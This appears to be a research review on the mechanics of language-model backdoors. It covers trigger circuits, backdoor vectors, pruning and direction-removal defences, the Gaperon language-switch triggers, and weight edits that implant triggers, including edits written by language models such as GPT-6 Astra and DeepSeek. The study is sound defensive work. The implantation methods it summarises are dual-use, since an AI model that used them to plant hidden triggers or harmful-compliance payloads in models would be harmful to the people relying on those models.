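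| Model and payload | Clean prompts: vector added | Clean prompts: random vector added | Triggered prompts: no intervention | Triggered prompts: vector subtracted | Triggered prompts: random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 48.4% | 1.9% | 100% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 66.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance | 85.2% | 6.7% | 75.8% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
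| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 100% | 0.7% | 91.9% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 48.0% | 3.6% | 100% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 26.6% | 0.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

Without the vector, the attack success rate on clean prompts was always zero. The random vectors did little, so the choice of heads matters. The vectors also work at similar layers to function vectors. In Llama 2, adding them worked best around layers 3 to 5, subtracting them worked best around layers 16 and 17, and they had almost no effect after layer 27. Later components seem to turn the vector into the payload, just as they turn a function vector into an antonym or a translation.

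In both models with the fixed refusal, subtracting the vector weakened the backdoor far more than ablating the 32 heads it came from. In Qwen2.5, the ASR fell to 25% after subtraction, compared with 90.6% after ablation. Ablation only removes what those heads contribute, while subtraction can push the state past zero in the opposite direction, which may also cancel contributions from other heads. The vector's success therefore shows that these heads' outputs point in a direction that controls the backdoor, but it doesn't show that these heads alone carry it.

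### Reworded refusals and lost usefulness

An independent replication of the fixed-refusal experiments reached similar ASRs in both models, but found that many of the apparent cures were not real. The reworded Llama 2 refusals described earlier come from this replication, and they made up 58 of the 256 outputs after 32 heads were removed.

To measure whether the model was useful again, the replication used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. The replication's author labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256. A second look at the 24 disagreements showed that Gemini had been wrong in 13 and the author in 11.

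The replication then calculated a behavioural attack success rate from the share of good answers:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (good answers after the intervention / good answers expected without the trigger)

Dividing by the expected share matters because the fine-tuned models were imperfect even without the trigger. Llama 2 should have given good answers to 65.63% of the prompts. With the backdoor vector subtracted at its best layer, it gave good answers to 30.47%, so the behavioural ASR was

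1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 53.6%

After the intervention, more than half of the backdoor's effect on answer quality remained. The effect fell by about 46 percentage points from 100%, compared with 95 points on the original measure. In Qwen2.5, good answers recovered to 20.70%, against an expected 73.83%. The backdoor's effect there fell by about 28 points, compared with 75 on the original measure.

Part of the shortfall may be new damage rather than remaining backdoor behavior, because this measure counts any bad answer against the intervention. Either way, the defender doesn't get the original model back. Selecting a layer by ASR also gave a poor result in Llama 2. Layer 20 had the best ASR, but 69.5% of the answers there were the same shortened refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 instead gave about ten times as many good answers.

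Removing more heads also made both models give fewer good answers on prompts without the trigger and begin refusing harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, the decline started after only two heads were removed, before ablation had weakened the backdoor much. At least some of these heads therefore probably have other functions besides carrying the backdoor.

The criticism applies mainly to switching the backdoor off. When Yu and colleagues added the vector to clean prompts, they counted only the exact refusal sentence as a success, so if the model also refused in other words, the true effect would be larger than the reported 66% and 48%. The evidence that a few heads' outputs can switch this payload on is therefore less affected than the evidence that the backdoor needs those heads. The replication covered only the fixed refusal, and nobody has applied the same measure to the other two payloads.

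### Learning which units to remove

Scoring heads one at a time can miss units that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, searched for the whole set at once in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. It worked mostly with units much smaller than heads, which it calls neurons and defines broadly as single outputs of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP parts of each layer.

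Each unit gets a mask that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. A mask with only two values has no useful gradient, so the method trains a number between 0 and 1 for each mask, rounds it when running the model, and ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. Training takes about 30 minutes on 100 examples.

For backdoors, the method learns two masks together. One defines a clean model, which should give normal answers whether or not the trigger is present. The other defines a backdoor circuit, a set of units that should produce the payload on triggered inputs with every other unit switched off. A further penalty controls the size and overlap of the two sets. If m_u is 1 when unit u stays in the clean model and c_u is 1 when it belongs to the backdoor circuit, the penalty is

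Σ (m_u c_u + 0.5 (1 − m_u) + 5 c_u), summed over all units u

The terms discourage sharing units between the two sets, removing units from the clean model and including units in the circuit.

The payloads were again a fixed refusal, compliance with harmful requests and a wrong label, but this time a poetic style triggered the wrong label instead of fixed words. The table shows the ASR on datasets not used to implant the backdoor, and the largest drop in score across three tests of general ability (school mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning).

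| Model and payload | Units removed | ASR before → after | Largest fall in ability | Units in the stand-alone circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, fixed refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.4% | 1.6 points | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 1.7 points | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% → 30.1% | 3.3 points | 8.9% |
| Qwen3, fixed refusal | 0.18% | 99.6% → 5.5% | None | 6.8% |
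| Qwen3, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 3.3 points | 3.2% |
| Qwen3, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% → 6.6% | 2.4 points | 1.2% |

These results are more consistent than those from ranking heads, and the ability tests make them more convincing. For the fixed refusal in Llama 3.1, Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the wording of the answers matched reference answers. On triggered prompts from the original dataset, removing the units raised the score from 2.9% to 52.7%. A reworded refusal would match a reference answer poorly, so the model must often have started answering again. But the trigger still had some effect, because clean prompts scored 72.1% after the removal. That was down from 80.2% before it, so ordinary answers had also changed somewhat.

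One of their control experiments shows why the ability tests were necessary. Without the rounding trick, the method removed only 0.10% of units and brought the ASR to zero, but the payload disappeared because the model had stopped working. Its score on the mathematics test also fell from 72.5% to zero. The ASR alone would have made this look like a better result.

The percentages are smaller than the 3% in *Backdoor Attribution* partly because the units are smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model has hundreds of thousands of these units, so 0.42% is still thousands. When Yu and colleagues restricted the masks to whole attention heads, they had to remove 3.61% of the heads in Llama 3.1, or about 37, and the fixed refusal's ASR on unfamiliar data fell to 14.4%. Removing a similar number of individually ranked heads had left the ASR at 69.5% in Llama 2 and 90.6% in Qwen2.5. The models and triggers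 differ, but the gap suggests that choosing the heads jointly matters as much as how many are removed.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of similar size, in which removing 0.1% of neurons cut the attack success rate by over 95% in relative terms.

### Removing a backdoor and reproducing it

The set of units that *SafeSeek* removes differs from the circuit that reproduces the backdoor on its own, although Yu and colleagues describe them as if they were the same. For the fixed refusal in Llama 3.1, the removed set is 0.42% of units and the stand-alone circuit is about 1.7%, four times as many. In Qwen3, the two differ in size nearly fortyfold.

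This is expected of a mechanism with several necessary steps, because removing one step can disable it even though it needs all of them to work. The removed set shows defenders how little may need to change to break the backdoor. The stand-alone circuit is a better guide to how much of the model can produce the payload, but it needs careful interpretation because training a mask can strengthen a behaviour as well as locate it. In the harmful-compliance case in Llama 3.1, the stand-alone circuit reached an ASR of 100%, compared with 90.6% for the full backdoored model on the same kind of data.

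Yu and colleagues also conclude that backdoor circuits are "orthogonal" to the model's normal abilities, meaning that the two rely on separate parts. Their evidence is that the clean model and the backdoor circuit share only a very small part of the network's units. For the fixed refusal in Llama 3.1, they share 1.70% of all units. But the circuit itself is only about 1.7% of all units, so nearly all of it also belongs to the clean model. The same is true in Qwen3, where the overlap is 6.75% and the circuit about 6.8%.

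The sizes alone lead to much the same conclusion. The clean model contains everything except the removed units. Even if all the removed units (0.42%) belonged to the circuit (1.7%), about three quarters of the circuit (1.28%) would remain in the clean model. By the same calculation, at least 92% of the circuit would remain in each of the other five cases.

Many of the units that the clean model shares with the stand-alone circuit could be idle in normal use, because the method keeps a unit in the clean model unless there is a reason to remove it. However, the penalty did favor removing them, since keeping a circuit unit in the clean model adds 1 to the penalty for the overlap, and removing it adds only 0.5. Nearly all of them stayed, which suggests either that normal answers depended on them or that training stopped before it had separated the two sets. Removing the entire stand-alone circuit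 and repeating the ability tests would help to decide between these explanations, but the published tests cover only the much smaller removed set.

### One direction, many components

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found more direct evidence that a backdoor can share internal machinery with normal behaviour. They averaged the residual stream over responses to triggered prompts, subtracted the average for ordinary prompts, and made a small correction to get one backdoor direction per layer. Removing the backdoor direction from the layers' outputs largely suppressed the backdoor. It also made the model answer harmful requests more often, because the direction overlapped with several directions involved in refusal.

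A made-up example shows why overlap causes this damage. Suppose a harmful request produces a refusal signal of strength 10, and the refusal and backdoor directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Erasing the backdoor direction reduces the refusal signal to 10 × (1 − 0.6²) = 6.4, which may be too weak to stop the model from complying.

Their method, NEEDLE, avoids this by working with the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions. If b is the backdoor direction, u is that outside part and W is a matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

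W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

After the edit, the layer can no longer write along b, but its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. Edits to early layers still alter the inputs of later ones, so Kim and colleagues work through the layers in order and correct the remaining drift. In their comparison with other defences, NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and changed the model's ordinary outputs least.

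A single direction is a pattern in the residual stream, and any number of heads and MLPs can write to it. NEEDLE edits the attention and MLP output matrices in every layer from 12 to 34. A backdoor can therefore have a simple internal signal and still involve a large share of the network. For an attacker or a defender who can overwrite activations, that signal may matter more than the number of components that produce it.

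### The need for a known trigger

Nearly all of these results come from researchers who already knew the trigger. Yu and colleagues needed triggered prompts to calculate each head's average output and the payload to score the heads. *SafeSeek* trains its masks on pairs of clean and triggered inputs. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that someone has already identified the trigger and can insert it into any prompt. Li and colleagues are the exception, since their method searches for trigger-like tokens itself.

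Knowing the trigger makes the mechanism look easier to find than it would be in practice, because a small set of components is hard to spot among hundreds of thousands when nothing is activating it. The size of the set is also weak evidence of how many other sets would work. *SafeSeek* reports one solution per backdoor, and when Nam and colleagues repeated a similar search for ordinary tasks, different starting points often led to different heads.

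## Does an implanted trigger reuse the components that normally select the behaviour?

In the best-studied case, an implanted trigger partly reuses the components that normally select the behaviour. Researchers at Inria traced triggers that switch a model's output from English to French or German. Many attention heads in the early layers each contribute a little to recognising the trigger. Later in the model, the trigger affects some of the same heads that set the output language in ordinary text. *SafeSeek* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about other backdoors, but much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured overlap.

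### The Gaperon models

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released a family of French-English models with 1.5 billion (called 1B in later papers), 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two triggers during pretraining, each made of three Latin words. The poisoned documents start in English and switch to French or German after the trigger.

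The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data. The models saw 25,600 poisoned documents for each language, and each document only once. Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents that were newer than the training data:

| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

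The German trigger works almost as well as the French one, although German made up less than 1% of the training data.

The number of poisoned documents is about a hundred times the 250 that were enough to make a model output gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Using far fewer poisoned documents may fail. The developers of Apertus, another open model family, planted a German trigger using 50 conversations, each repeated twice, and Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to respond to it reliably.

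### Why study a language switch?

A language switch is a limited change of task, because the model still continues the user's text, but in another language.

The switch is also easy to measure. A language-identification program can label each output, and comparing the logits of French and English tokens gives a graded score before the model has written anything. Harmful answers are harder to score, and even for a fixed refusal, counting exact matches has proved misleading. Souly and colleagues used a language switch in some of their experiments because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model.

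In ordinary models, the choice of language is a fairly separate part of task selection. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied how models translate sentences when the prompt contains five example translations and no instructions. They hid the target language by translating the examples into a mixture of languages, and separately hid the need to preserve meaning by pairing each sentence with an unrelated one in the target language. They then used activation patching to find the attention heads that restored each kind of information.

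In each case, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same across 20 translation directions. The heads for language and for meaning were mostly different. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning overlapped by about 23%.

Adding the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each group let a model translate about as well without instructions as with them. Ablating the language heads made it fail to keep to the target language. A few heads therefore largely determine the language in ordinary translation, and a trigger might activate heads like these.

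### Finding trigger heads and language heads

To test this in the Gaperon models, Lasnier and colleagues needed control phrases that resembled the trigger but did nothing. For each language, they made ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, both in total and in each word. They also took 1,000 English passages newer than the training data and split each into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another model translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

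To find the trigger heads for French, they gave the model an English opening followed by a fake trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, much as in the search for function-vector heads. They scored the head by how much this changed the log-probability of the French continuation's first token. For example, a head that raises the token's probability from 1% to 2% scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

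Lasnier and colleagues searched for language heads without using triggers. They averaged each head's output over prompts that opened in French, then inserted that average into prompts that opened in English. A head that scores high on this test helps the model produce French because the preceding text is French.

They ran both tests on all three models and kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each, because no more than about ten ever stood out.

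### How many heads do they share?

Lasnier and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If two sets of ten have m heads in common, they contain 20 − m different heads altogether, so

J = m / (20 − m)

Across the three models and two languages, between three and six of the ten trigger heads were also among the ten language heads. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets, therefore ranged from 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14). In the 8B model, the two sets shared five heads for French and six for German.

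Chance would produce almost no overlap. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average (10 × 10 / 1,024), and the expected Jaccard index is below 0.01 in every model. The probability of sharing five heads by chance is less than one in a million.

However, this calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to reach the top ten. Some heads, especially late ones, may affect the next token in almost any experiment. Both tests scored heads by their effect on the same French or German token, so these heads could rank highly in both. Lasnier and colleagues compared their results only with random sets. A stricter baseline would be the overlap with heads that matter for an unrelated behaviour.

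The language heads are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoned training. The tests found many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, as for French and German.

The two triggers also shared three of ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. The merged backdoors in *Backdoor Collapse* shared components too. But triggers can share components with each other without sharing them with normal behaviour, so the comparison with language heads is more important here.

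### What do the shared heads write?

The same head could produce different outputs in the two situations, so Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language.

The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six combinations of model and language. The exception was French in the 1B model, at 0.13. Similarities between outputs for different languages were nearer to zero. The head therefore writes a vector related to French after either the French trigger or French text, and a different vector for German, much as function-vector heads write different vectors for different tasks.

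Much of what the head writes after the trigger differs from what it writes after French text. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.37 in the 8B model, which puts them about 68 degrees apart. French in the 8B model is the case that researchers have examined in most detail.

### Does the trigger need the shared heads?

Lasnier and colleagues also ablated the shared heads and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They compared this with the change from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads.

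For German, ablating the shared heads made the continuation harder to predict in all three models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. Perplexity rose by about 0.2 to 50, with much larger increases in the 1B and 24B models than in the 8B model. The researchers could not explain this difference. For French, the ablation had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models.

Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. Backup heads could have this effect. Alternatively, the shared heads may never have contributed much to French in the larger models. The Jaccard index can't distinguish these explanations because it counts heads without weighting them by how much each one contributes.

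### The three-phase circuit

Kulumba and colleagues (May 2026) traced the French trigger's effect through the 8B model in more detail. They placed the trigger at the end of English prompts and used activation patching to locate the source of the preference for French. To make the corrupted prompts, they mostly replaced the trigger's nine tokens with random noise. They divide the process into three phases.

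Early attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens and write it to the last position. Restoring the state at every trigger position recovers nearly all the preference for French from layer 0 onwards, as expected, since the tokens contain the information. Restoring only the last position has little effect in the earliest layers, but recovery rises steeply around layers 4 and 5. The last position therefore seems to collect most of the information between layers 3 and 7.

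No single head dominates this phase. Kulumba and colleagues tested all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and the strongest recovered only 2 to 3% of the effect. The top ten together recovered about 20 to 25%.

The heads seem to assemble each Latin word from its tokens and then combine the words, and word order has little effect. Of the five other possible word orders, four still triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, full reversal, did so about 70% of the time. When the researchers shuffled tokens across word boundaries, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

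During latent propagation, from about layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that no component in these layers adds to it, but their results suggest that layer 17 may be an exception. Restoring its attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, though this figure varied widely between prompts. Disabling that layer's attention did not stop the switch well enough to establish its role.

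The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, converts the signal into higher logits for French tokens. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as restoring the component with the next-largest effect.

The 3% and the 62% aren't directly comparable, because the MLP's restored output already reflected everything the earlier layers had done with the trigger.

In six of the ten cases checked, the noisy prompts made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or other broken text. The researchers repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for later layers changed by only about 3 percentage points, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% before. The overall sequence of phases stayed the same, but the point at which the signal reaches the last position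 is less certain.

### The single-position bottleneck

In the reverse test, Kulumba and colleagues kept the trigger in the prompt but replaced the state at the last position with noise, one layer at a time. The preference for French disappeared whichever layer they changed. Using states from prompts with common words instead of noise removed about 95% of the preference.

They conclude that the whole circuit passes through one position, with no parallel route. How much this shows depends on the layer:

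- In the last layer, the result follows from the transformer's design, because the model calculates the next token from that position alone.
- In the earliest layers, the last position still mostly represents the trigger's final token, so spoiling it damages the trigger itself.
- In the middle layers, the test is more informative. Later heads could still read the eight other trigger tokens, but they didn't rebuild the signal.

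When Wen and colleagues tested prompt injections, overwriting the last position had little effect until well past the middle of the network. The Latin trigger, by contrast, seems to depend more on information the model gathers early.

In another experiment, Kulumba and colleagues hid the trigger's tokens from the attention heads in different layers, and layers 0 and 17 mattered most. This complicates the idea of a single early reading, because some information may still reach the last position as late as layer 17, although only if the early signal is already there.

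The bottleneck also concerns only the first token after the trigger. Once the model has written a few French words, later positions can attend to them. Nobody has tested whether the rest of the French output still depends on the original position.

A defender could intervene at the bottleneck, but this risks damaging the output, because the last position also holds the other information the model uses to continue the text. Kulumba and colleagues found that disrupting that position could make the output nonsensical.

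### Why language probes miss the signal

Although Kulumba and colleagues' linear probes classified ordinary French sentences correctly at every layer, they missed the trigger's signal in the middle layers. On triggered prompts, the probability they gave to French was close to zero between layers 17 and 26 and rose to nearly 100% only at the last layer.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction. They calculated this direction by subtracting the state for each of 30 English sentences from the state for its French translation and averaging the differences. They then checked whether the differences pointed the same way.

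The differences were consistent only in layers 0 to 5. The researchers acknowledge that layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden from the probes, have no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. Their evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that probes trained on ordinary sentences do not detect the trigger's signal in these layers.

This may simply be because a probe trained on whole sentences can learn to recognise the language the model has just read, whereas the trigger affects the language the model is about to write. The two are nearly always the same in ordinary text, but they differ after the trigger because the prompt contains only English and Latin.

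Kulumba and colleagues did not test English prompts with instructions to translate into French. These would be a useful control because the model would again process one language before producing another. If the probes also failed to detect French there, the failure would not be specific to backdoors.

Antoun and colleagues' features detected the trigger almost perfectly in the same model's middle layers, so the signal is not inherently hard to read. But finding those features required prompts that contained the trigger.

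### Early detection and shared late stages

The two studies of attention heads seem to disagree about the French trigger in the 8B model. One found a few heads that stood out, and the other found that no head did much. They used different tests:

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What replaced the trigger | A similar Latin phrase | Noise or common words |
| What they measured | Probability of one French token | Preference for French over English tokens |
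| Which heads they tested | All layers | Layers 3 to 6 |
| Where the effect appeared | A few heads, mostly in the last third of the layers | Many heads, each with an effect of 3% or less |

The heads that the French trigger most clearly shared with ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues could not have found these heads in their head-by-head test, which covered only layers 3 to 6. The studies' results do agree on layer 17, which had the largest effect of any attention layer in Kulumba and colleagues' experiments and contains one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both triggers.

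The results fit together if many early heads detect the trigger and their signal later reaches components the model also uses for ordinary French. It is less clear how much of the switch depends on those shared components. Ablating the shared heads barely affected French, and Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the readout to the last MLP. They conclude that this MLP treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, but they patched it only on prompts containing the trigger or a scrambled version of it. They used ordinary French sentences as a reference for the probes and the French direction.

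Antoun and colleagues provide better evidence that the late stages are shared. After the last layer, the sparse-autoencoder feature that best detected the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from those prompts. The feature mostly promoted common French function words. By that point, the model's internal state after a trigger looked much like its state before any French output.

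They also trained autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, so the features came only from ordinary text. At layer 26, ablating a few of these features cut the rate of triggered switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. The triggers apparently depend on features that the model also uses in ordinary text. However, these were the best results from several autoencoders, and ablating features that the model needs to write French or German at all would have the same effect.

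The evidence about the detection stage is harder to interpret. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. They found none in ten layers of the 1B model. The larger model may have a general mechanism for recognising triggers, or these features may respond to any odd Latin phrase. The experiment doesn't rule out the second explanation, because both triggers are unusual Latin phrases and the comparison texts were translation requests and ordinary training data, without the matched fake triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used.

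### Why *SafeSeek* points the other way

*SafeSeek* (Yu et al.) concludes that backdoor circuits are separate from the parts of the model responsible for its normal abilities. Its backdoors were implanted at a different point in training from Gaperon's and made the model do different things. It also measured overlap differently.

Differences in measurement explain much of the disagreement. Lasnier and colleagues compared ten trigger heads with ten heads for a particular normal behaviour, whereas Yu and colleagues compared a small backdoor circuit with a clean model that contains over 99% of all units, including nearly the whole circuit. For the fixed refusal in Llama 3.1, the Jaccard index would be about 1.7 / 99.6, or 0.017, which is low only because the clean model is so much larger than the backdoor circuit.

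The methods also search for different things. Activation patching finds heads that respond to a contrast between prompts, while *SafeSeek* looks for units that can produce the payload. If several sets of units could do this, its overlap penalty favours the one that looks most separate.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the units behind ordinary refusals in Llama 3.1, and removing 0.32% of the model's units raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.8% to 96.1%. Checking whether the trigger for harmful compliance acts on the same units would have been a fairer comparison, but they don't report that overlap.

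Gaperon's triggers were in the data throughout pretraining, while the model was still learning French and German. Yu and colleagues added their backdoors to finished models by training small adjustments to the weights on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It isn't clear which approach should lead to more reuse of the normal components. A trigger learned during pretraining could become closely tied to abilities as they develop, but fine-tuning can also use abilities the model already has.

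Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a trigger will have a separate circuit, since at least some of the attention heads behind the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5 probably also had normal functions.

How much a trigger reuses may depend on its payload, the behaviour it produces. A switch to French can draw on everything the model already uses to write French, while a memorised refusal needs much less and so may have less to reuse. However, harmful compliance also depends on ordinary writing abilities, and Yu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about that backdoor as about the others. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components as language switches do.

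To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to implant the same payload in the same model in both ways, then measure the overlap with the same method. Existing models nearly allow this. Souly and colleagues implanted an English-to-German switch in a Pythia model during pretraining, and Clarke and colleagues created a trigger for German replies by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B. But the base models differ, and neither group looked for trigger heads.

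### Are trigger heads also function-vector heads?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much trigger heads overlap with function-vector heads. That measurement would be the most direct test of whether a trigger hijacks task selection.

Among studies of normal behaviour, *Translation Heads* comes closest to answering this question. The language heads it identifies help select part of a demonstrated task, and their average outputs can impose that part on a new prompt, much as a function vector does. But the study did not examine implanted triggers. Lasnier and colleagues examined triggers in Gaperon, but they identified language heads from the language of the preceding text and didn't use demonstrated tasks.

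The depth of the heads gives some reason to expect limited overlap between those a trigger uses and those that normally select a task. Function-vector heads in GPT-J are mostly in the early-middle layers, whereas the heads that Gaperon's triggers share with ordinary language processing are mostly in the last third of the network. These later heads may help produce output in a language that earlier components have already selected, in which case the trigger would bypass part of normal task selection instead of taking it over.

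Fine-tuned backdoors might be different, since the backdoor vectors in Llama 2 worked best when researchers added them in early layers. But nobody has compared the heads behind those vectors with the function-vector heads of the same model.

Gaperon-8B would be a good model to test first. Researchers could rank its heads on prompts that demonstrate translation into French, rank them again on prompts with the French trigger, and count how many heads appear in both top tens. Ranking them on unrelated tasks, such as antonyms, would provide the stricter baseline that the existing comparison lacks.

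## Can a trigger be written directly into weights or expert routing?

Researchers, and more recently language models, have implanted simple backdoors by changing a small, chosen part of a model's weights. If someone edits a single MLP and the trigger then works, changing that MLP was enough to create the backdoor. Poisoning the training data can't test this, because training can adjust every weight, and the backdoor may end up spread across far more of the model than it needs.

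### Editing a few MLPs

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique for changing individual facts in a language model. It edited MLP weights in three neighbouring middle layers, about 2% of GPT-2 XL's parameters and 3% of GPT-J's. The edit used 15 examples and took two minutes for GPT-2 XL and about six for GPT-J.

The attack success rate was close to 100% for payloads that forced a fixed label or a fixed false fact. A more flexible payload, which gave a negative opinion on whatever topic the user raised, worked about 96% of the time, and still worked more than 80% of the time after further training on clean instructions.

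Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 examples gave GPT-2 XL an ASR of 74% on sentiment labels and lowered its score on an unrelated question-answering test by a quarter. The direct edit lowered that score only from 44.5% to 44.3%. Accuracy on the target tasks also barely changed, but on some of them the model had little accuracy to lose. Without examples in the prompt, the original GPT-2 XL labelled sentiment correctly just 57.8% of the time.

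In GPT-2 XL, edits worked nearly every time across a band of about 20 middle layers, so success at one layer doesn't show that the layer is especially suited to holding the backdoor.

### Backdoors written by language models

*BadEdit* relied on people to choose the layers and work out the edit. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) tested whether language models could do both. Each of five models received the weights of a target network and a description of the desired backdoor, but couldn't see task data, run the target, compute gradients or learn how an edit had performed.

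The researchers targeted three models: a small network that reads handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model they had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The payload was always one fixed label.

| Editor | Digits: ASR | Images: ASR | Images: clean accuracy (92.0% before) | News: ASR | News: clean accuracy (94.8% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
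| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

Every editor succeeded on the digit reader without changing its clean accuracy, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the language model. Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek damaged the news classifier without giving it a working trigger. DeepSeek's attack success rate on the image classifier overstates how well its edit worked, because the edited classifier labeled 24% of ordinary images from other classes as airplanes, the attacker's chosen label, with no trigger present.

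GPT-6 Astra changed six weights in the digit reader and 119,300 in the news classifier, or 0.02% of the classifier's weights. Poisoned fine-tuning gave the news classifier the same 100% attack success rate but changed 99.8% of its weights, so most of those changes were unnecessary. The 119,300 weights could still be spread across many heads and MLPs, so the mechanism is not necessarily compact. Edit size also didn't predict success, since Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights in the news classifier to no effect.

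These results describe the edited models that the editors returned. Wang, Lu and Li did not have complete records of every request, so they can't say how often an editor would refuse or fail if asked again. They also did not establish how the successful edits work. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a plausible account of how its edit to the language model would detect the trigger, but they did not confirm it by experiment, and GPT-5.6 Sol's edit in the main comparison failed.

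### What changes when the editor can test its work

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did much better under looser rules. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave it several hundred labelled reviews and let it run the target model, check the results and revise its edit. DeepSeek still had no gradients or advice on where to edit. The payload made the target model classify positive reviews as negative.

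All 18 sessions succeeded, on three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. ASR averaged 99.2%, or 97.6% on reviews from a different website, and average clean accuracy barely changed. The editor's early attempts often activated the payload, but they also raised the error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points on text that merely resembled the trigger. After about four versions on average, the worst such increase in each session averaged below 4 points, though it reached 11 in one session. The ability to test and revise therefore probably explains much of the difference from DeepSeek's earlier failure, although the target models and payloads also differed.

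In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor settled on the last layer. The reason may be that the earlier, unedited layers had already mostly distinguished the trigger from similar text, so the edit only had to connect the result to a label. In one session, the model's internal response to the trigger in the first layer was at most five times as distinct as its response to similar text, but in the last layer it was 60 times as distinct.

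One of these edits changed a single neuron (one of the thousands of units inside an MLP) in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.0005% of the model's weights. It reached an ASR of 99.8% with no change in accuracy on clean reviews. This is the smallest sufficient change reported here for a language model, but its payload only reverses a label. The one edit to a middle layer also worked, but it lowered its model's score on a mathematics test by 6 percentage points.

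### Seven neurons and a fixed command

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Lazare, veni foras* with larger models that act as agents in a computer terminal. Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, came up with the central idea. The researchers picked six or seven neurons in the last MLP that had little effect on normal output, changed them, then trained only those neurons further.

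Changing seven of the more than 12,000 last-layer neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B made it predict the full payload in 99.7% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger. Changing six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B made it do so in 83.7%. Neither edited model produced the payload in any recorded session without the trigger. The edited Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had one attempt per task, so a difference this small could be chance.

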